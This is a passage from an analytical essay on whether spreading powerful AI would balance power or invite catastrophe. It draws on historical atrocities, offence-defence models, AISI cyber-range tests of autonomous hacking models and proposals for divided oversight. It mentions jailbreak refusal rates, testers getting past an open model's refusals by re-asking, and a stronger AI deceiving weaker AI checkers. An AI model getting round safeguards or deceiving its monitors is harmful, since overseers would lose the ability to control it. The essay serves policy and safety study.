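Independence can't be the whole explanation, because China was independent when the Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions. The economist Amartya Sen gives more credit to elections and a free press, since a government that faces both will find out about a famine and suffer for ignoring it. But Sen and Jean Drèze also pointed out that ordinary hunger and disease kept India's death rate so far above China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine every eight years or so. Voters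 punished a government for a sudden disaster much more reliably than for deaths that happened every year.

### Harm that brought no gain

Herd may be right that plenty would end most harm done for gain, and that honest advice would prevent many disasters caused by error. He also writes that every historical example he has come across had mainly practical causes, but the Nazis are a clear counterexample. In November 1943, when Germany was desperately short of workers, the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners around Lublin in two days, many of whom had been working for its war industries. The regime had stolen everything it could from Jewish people, but by then killing them deprived it of workers, so more wealth would only have made the killing easier.

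Rulers can also do harm because they think they are helping. From the late nineteenth century, the United States sent Native American children to boarding schools that banned their languages and religions. Many of the schools' supporters believed this would save the children. In 2024 the Interior Department counted at least 973 children who had died at the schools. The ruler cousin_it describes, who tries to improve people against their will, would be doing much the same, and he might never learn that he was wrong.

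Even an unusually good king may exclude some of his people. Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan made his subjects' happiness an official goal and voluntarily gave up absolute power. But in the early 1990s, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, about a sixth of the population, fled or were forced out under his government. His treatment of the majority alone would probably suggest that Herd was right about secure rulers.

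Herd's argument that generosity would require little sacrifice is strongest where harm comes from indifference. But a ruler still has to notice people and give the order to help them. Obiang and Gordon could both have prevented a great deal of misery with little loss of comfort to themselves.

### A ruler who needs nobody

These cases show that people are often in danger when a ruler stops needing their work but still wants something they have. The cases can't show what happens when he wants nothing from them, because that has hardly ever happened. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, may be the closest example. India gains nothing from them and could easily overpower them, yet it forbids anyone to land there. But there are probably no more than a few hundred islanders, and India's government answers to voters.

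Past rulers may have treated people worse than a ruler with an obedient army of machines would, because they feared their rivals and were short of land, labour and money. But history could also be too hopeful a guide, because even the worst of them depended on people who might object. From 1940 the Nazi regime gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, whom its propaganda described as a burden on those who could work. In August 1941, after a Catholic bishop condemned the killings in a sermon, Hitler ordered the gassing to stop, probably in part because he needed public support for the war. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients less openly, with drugs and starvation. A ruler with an army of machines would need neither the public's support to fight a war nor people to carry out the killing.

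## Whether spreading powerful AI would keep power balanced

cousin_it thinks that spreading powerful AI widely would let many people check one another and leave them some means of resisting whoever was strongest, but Seth Herd thinks doing so could get everybody killed.

They disagree less than that suggests, and both could be right. While they were exchanging drafts, Herd realised that cousin_it was mostly arguing against putting an elite in charge of powerful AI, and that he himself was mostly arguing against giving everyone AI that could take over the world. Herd thinks today's freely available models probably make the world safer, but he objects to spreading AI that can invent devastating weapons or build much better AI on its own.

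### Why attackers might not get far ahead

People who oppose wide access often argue that one person with powerful AI could threaten the whole world. cousin_it answers that doing so would keep getting harder, because everyone else's technology improves too. If somebody made a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI could design a cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and an intelligence agency's AI could stop a cyberattack.

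In the comments, he also denies that mass killing has become steadily easier for small groups. Only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons, and powerful countries could always kill huge numbers of people, as the Mongols did. He thinks the most likely exceptions are weapons that copy themselves, such as germs and computer worms, but he expects defences against those to improve as well. He admits that somebody might one day invent a device that could be built in a basement and used to hold the world to ransom, but he considers the danger from unaccountable rulers much more certain.

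In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, develops an idea from an earlier essay that he calls defensive acceleration. He doesn't assume that defences will keep up by themselves, so he wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and to favour ones that work without a central authority. His reasoning depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with stopping the attack. Small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, as the Swiss did, but if attacking is easy, Buterin expects people to fight until the strongest rules, or to accept a protector who then stays in charge permanently.

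He imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and cheap pocket testers warn people when to put on a mask or stay at home. Only about 60% of people follow the advice, but the outbreak still dies out. Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, filtered air halves that, and masks and staying at home cut what remains by 40%. Each case then leads to

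3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

new cases, so the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone, and nobody has to force anyone to do anything.

One objection Buterin found especially compelling is that there may not be time to build all these defences if AI that matches people is three years away and superintelligence arrives three years after that. He therefore accepts that the world might also need a way to slow AI down.

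cousin_it's argument has a different weakness. Several of his defenders are governments, and he expects the really big weapons to be "preventable by the big guy with the big AI". That may protect the world from terrorists, but somebody with AI strong enough to stop every other threat might also be able to defeat everybody else.

### Why defence might have to win everywhere

Herd argues that history is a poor guide here because no earlier kind of power could rapidly create new kinds of power. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of force, whereas powerful AI could design a weapon that nobody has prepared for, or a better AI that could design an even more dangerous weapon. Even if defenders could handle drones and cyberattacks, an attacker could choose a kind of weapon the defenders couldn't handle.

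If there are *k* kinds of weapon and each has an independent chance *d* of being one that defenders can handle, the chance that they can handle all of them is

*d*<sup>*k*</sup>

If defences have an independent 95% chance of working against each kind of weapon, the chance that they work against every kind is about 60% for ten kinds and 21% for thirty. The number of people with access matters too. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion has 800 such people. If each made one attempt, defences that stopped each attempt 99.9% of the time would still have a 55% chance of letting at least one through.

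These sums somewhat overstate the danger. Some precautions work against many weapons at once, as clean air does against most airborne diseases, and most successful attacks wouldn't threaten everybody. A weapon with no defence against it can also be tolerable if it is hard enough to make. There is no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, but the materials are scarce and governments watch for them. So each weapon only has to be hard to use, hard to make or easy to deter, which is a weaker requirement than Herd's.

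Herd could reply that AI may make dangerous things easier to make. As factories and computers became more efficient, smaller sites could do more harm, and people could hide them underground, under the sea or in space. Somebody would then have to watch ever smaller pieces of equipment. This creates the dilemma at the centre of his case, because a monitor that could see into every workshop and stop whatever it disliked would have the very power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent.

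### A contest that happens only once

In an earlier essay, Herd compared a world of many powerful AIs to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. When people deal with each other repeatedly, they often cooperate because anyone who cheats can expect punishment next time. But suppose several governments have AI that can improve itself, and one tells its AI to hide, build factories out of sight and keep improving until it finds an attack that will defeat the others. If the attack works, the others can't punish it, so the most vicious player wins.

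A simple model shows what this argument needs. Let victory be worth 1 to a government, defeat 0 and lasting peace *v*. It has *m* rivals, and each has an independent chance *q* of attacking it first and winning. If its own attack would succeed with probability *s*, it does better by attacking whenever

*s* > *v* × (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If *v* is 0.9 and *q* is 5%, waiting is worth about 0.86 with one rival, so a government with an 80% chance of victory should wait. With nine rivals, waiting is worth only 0.57, so the same government should attack. Herd fears the spread of such AI because every new owner gives the others another reason to strike first, even if none of them wants a war.

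But the calculation assumes that one attack would defeat all nine rivals as easily as one. If the attacker had to beat each separately, with an 80% chance each time, its chance of beating them all would be only 13%, so it should wait. More rivals would then make the world safer. One reader of Herd's essay argued similarly about nuclear weapons, saying that everybody else is a natural alliance against an aggressor. A flaw in software that all nine governments used might let an attacker disable them together, while nine different sets of hidden submarines would be much harder to destroy. A world of many AIs might therefore be stable if the AIs differed enough, but very unstable if they were all copies of one AI.

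The model also requires the attacker to hide its preparations and escape retaliation. Another reader saw a conflict with Herd's claim that the first group with such AI probably couldn't stop everyone else from building it. If whoever attacks first wins, that group could attack before it had any rivals. Herd replied that such an attack might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off and somebody worse might do it later. That answers the objection, but the result then depends on who has the AI and how long they hold back, so the logic of the game no longer makes disaster inevitable.

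Each side would also have superhuman advice, which might, as Herd hopes, help them find an agreement that people would miss. He thinks that if a handful of governments controlled such AI, the world could survive for a while, as it has with nine nuclear powers, but not indefinitely.

### Limits, small clubs and divided watchmen

Most people can have access to AI with limits. Companies already sell strong models to nearly anyone who can pay, and train them to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals are getting more reliable. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

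If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, somebody who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But each attempt would also give OpenAI a chance to notice. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky and monitors more of what those users do.

Limits on AI can also favour defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme that gives some security professionals a special version of its AI. In testing, this version answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. The programme gives defenders a head start, but it also lets a private company decide who deserves protection. One reader of the debate thought the public should have more say over such limits.

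A few balanced powers might avoid both a single ruler and a world full of superweapons. Herd finds this plausible mainly for the United States and China, because each could use its nuclear weapons to deter the other from sabotaging its AI. But balance between rulers does little to protect the people they rule. The United States and the Soviet Union balanced each other's power for forty years, and Soviet citizens still couldn't vote out their government. If neither power needed its people's work, both might spend everything on competing with each other, as cousin_it fears.

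Another possibility is to keep the monitoring but divide control of it. Herd suggests that AI systems whose workings anyone could verify might answer questions about security, such as whether a factory is making a weapon, without revealing anything else. Encryption could prevent any one official from looking further by requiring several custodians to agree before anybody can see private records. Raising the number who must agree makes abuse harder, but it also makes it easier for corrupt custodians to block a genuine investigation. Suppose five of seven independent custodians have to agree, and each has a 20% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least five are corrupt, and could abuse the system, is about 0.5%, while the chance that at least three are corrupt, and could block an investigation, is about 15%.

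Buterin proposes something similar for slowing AI down. Chips used for large-scale AI would run only if three international bodies all signed a permit every week, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's chips and spare another's. He would use this control only in an emergency, to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

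This is a clever way to let people stop something without letting them control it. But because all three signatures are required, a government that took control of just one of the signing bodies could threaten to halt everyone's AI, including that of hospitals and banks. It could do more damage if it had secretly kept some chips that needed no permit. Buterin himself thinks armies are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and governments usually exempt their armies from safety rules.

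### What attackers could do by December 2026

People can best test these arguments in computer security, because AI can already attack networks by itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat the network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had defeated it in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

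Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model solved the simulation in 12 out of 12 runs and the older one in 11 out of 11. The older model's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. The newer model's typical run cost $168.

The conditions favoured the attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and that the network had automatic protection but no person or AI responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users and used none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber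 Security Centre (NCSC) said it may have been better defended than many real networks. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. He also stressed that the test didn't show they could evade a good security team.

These models still fail against real systems some of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39% of hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol at 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

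These results measure attack and are weak evidence about the balance between attack and defense, because nobody was using equally good AI to defend. Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine their systems from the inside and fix the flaws they find. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test copy of its own research platform and found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

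People have to install defences, while an attacker can use a new model the day it appears. The NCSC wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, but many still have flaws that are years old. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a real account, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. This evidence supports cousin_it's view that defences are possible, but weakens his assumption that they will be in place when an attack comes. Buterin proposes making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it first.

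Delay is more dangerous when attacks cost little. If better security cut the chance of a successful attack from 100% to 1%, an attacker who paid $168 per attempt would spend an average of $16,800 per success. That would deter a vandal but not someone trying to rob a bank. Defenders would also need to catch attackers or make success extremely rare.

### Whether weaker AI can restrain stronger AI

AI already spreads quickly. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor its use or take it back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. These figures cover only hacking, and open models may lag by more or less in other fields. Safeguards hardly mattered in the tests, since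 only one model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

The NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models at hacking during 2027. That is encouraging for people worried about a monopoly on AI, but alarming for people relying on companies to limit dangerous uses. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency, raised the second concern in a December speech. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

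A lag of a few months may still be enough for the leader to win. In August 2026, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol to security professionals. By December, AISI had found that newer OpenAI models could always do something that GPT-5.6 Sol never could. If AI speeds up research, the same lag will matter more. If a century of progress took ten years, being six months behind would be like being five years behind now. Open models could therefore trail closed ones by fewer months while their military disadvantage grew.

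Giving everyone the same model wouldn't give them equal power either, because somebody who downloads a model doesn't get the chips to run many copies of it. At $168 a run, a person with $1,680 could attempt ten attacks like those in AISI's test, while a government with $1 billion could attempt about six million. A handful of large technology companies own much of the world's AI computing power, so releasing a model to everyone would still leave those companies, and the governments that can command them, far stronger than anyone else.

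cousin_it expects ordinary people to use their AI for small-scale resistance and self-reliance. Herd considers a comparison with guns, which don't let citizens defeat an army but do make oppressing them more costly. He doubts that it holds for superintelligence. A ruler with machine soldiers would certainly survive a revolt, he thinks, and the only question is how much force he would need. Even that could matter to people living under a ruler who disliked bloodshed.

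Wide access to weaker AI would probably do more to stop someone from capturing power than to remove them afterward. While a plotter still needs soldiers and officials, they might use a weaker AI they trust to check his claims. The weaker AI might also find a hidden flaw in a program that a much stronger AI had written, since checking work is often easier than doing it. But these checks work only if the stronger AI can't deceive the weaker one, and a superintelligence might do that easily.

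### Measuring the balance and the lead

AISI could learn a lot by repeating its test with AI defenders, starting with ones as good as the attackers and then using open models three, six and twelve months older. If the older models usually stopped the attack, cousin_it's hope that many weaker AIs can restrain a stronger one would be much more plausible. If only an equal could stop it, a small lead would be enough to dominate, at least in cyberspace. The test should also record how much each side spent, because even an effective defence won't protect most people if it costs a thousand times as much as the attack.

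Other fields need their own measurements, because we can't infer much about disease from a good result for computer networks. A software repair can reach millions of machines in a day, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. Governments could run realistic drills and measure how long it takes to detect a simulated outbreak, produce a treatment and get it to most of the population. If those times fell faster than the time it takes to design a new threat, wide access would become safer. Buterin's filters and testers could be especially valuable, because people could install them before anyone knew what the next virus was.

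Researchers could also track how long each leader's advantage lasts in hacking and other fields. They should measure both the length of the lead and how much the leader can do in that time. A six-month lead is fairly harmless if a decisive weapon takes five years to build, but could be enough to seize power if the weapon takes five weeks.

None of this would fully answer Herd, because nobody can run a drill against a weapon that hasn't been invented. The best substitute might be to give one team of experts and AI systems a year to devise new kinds of attack on paper, under strict secrecy, and then see how many of those attacks a second team could counter with existing defences.
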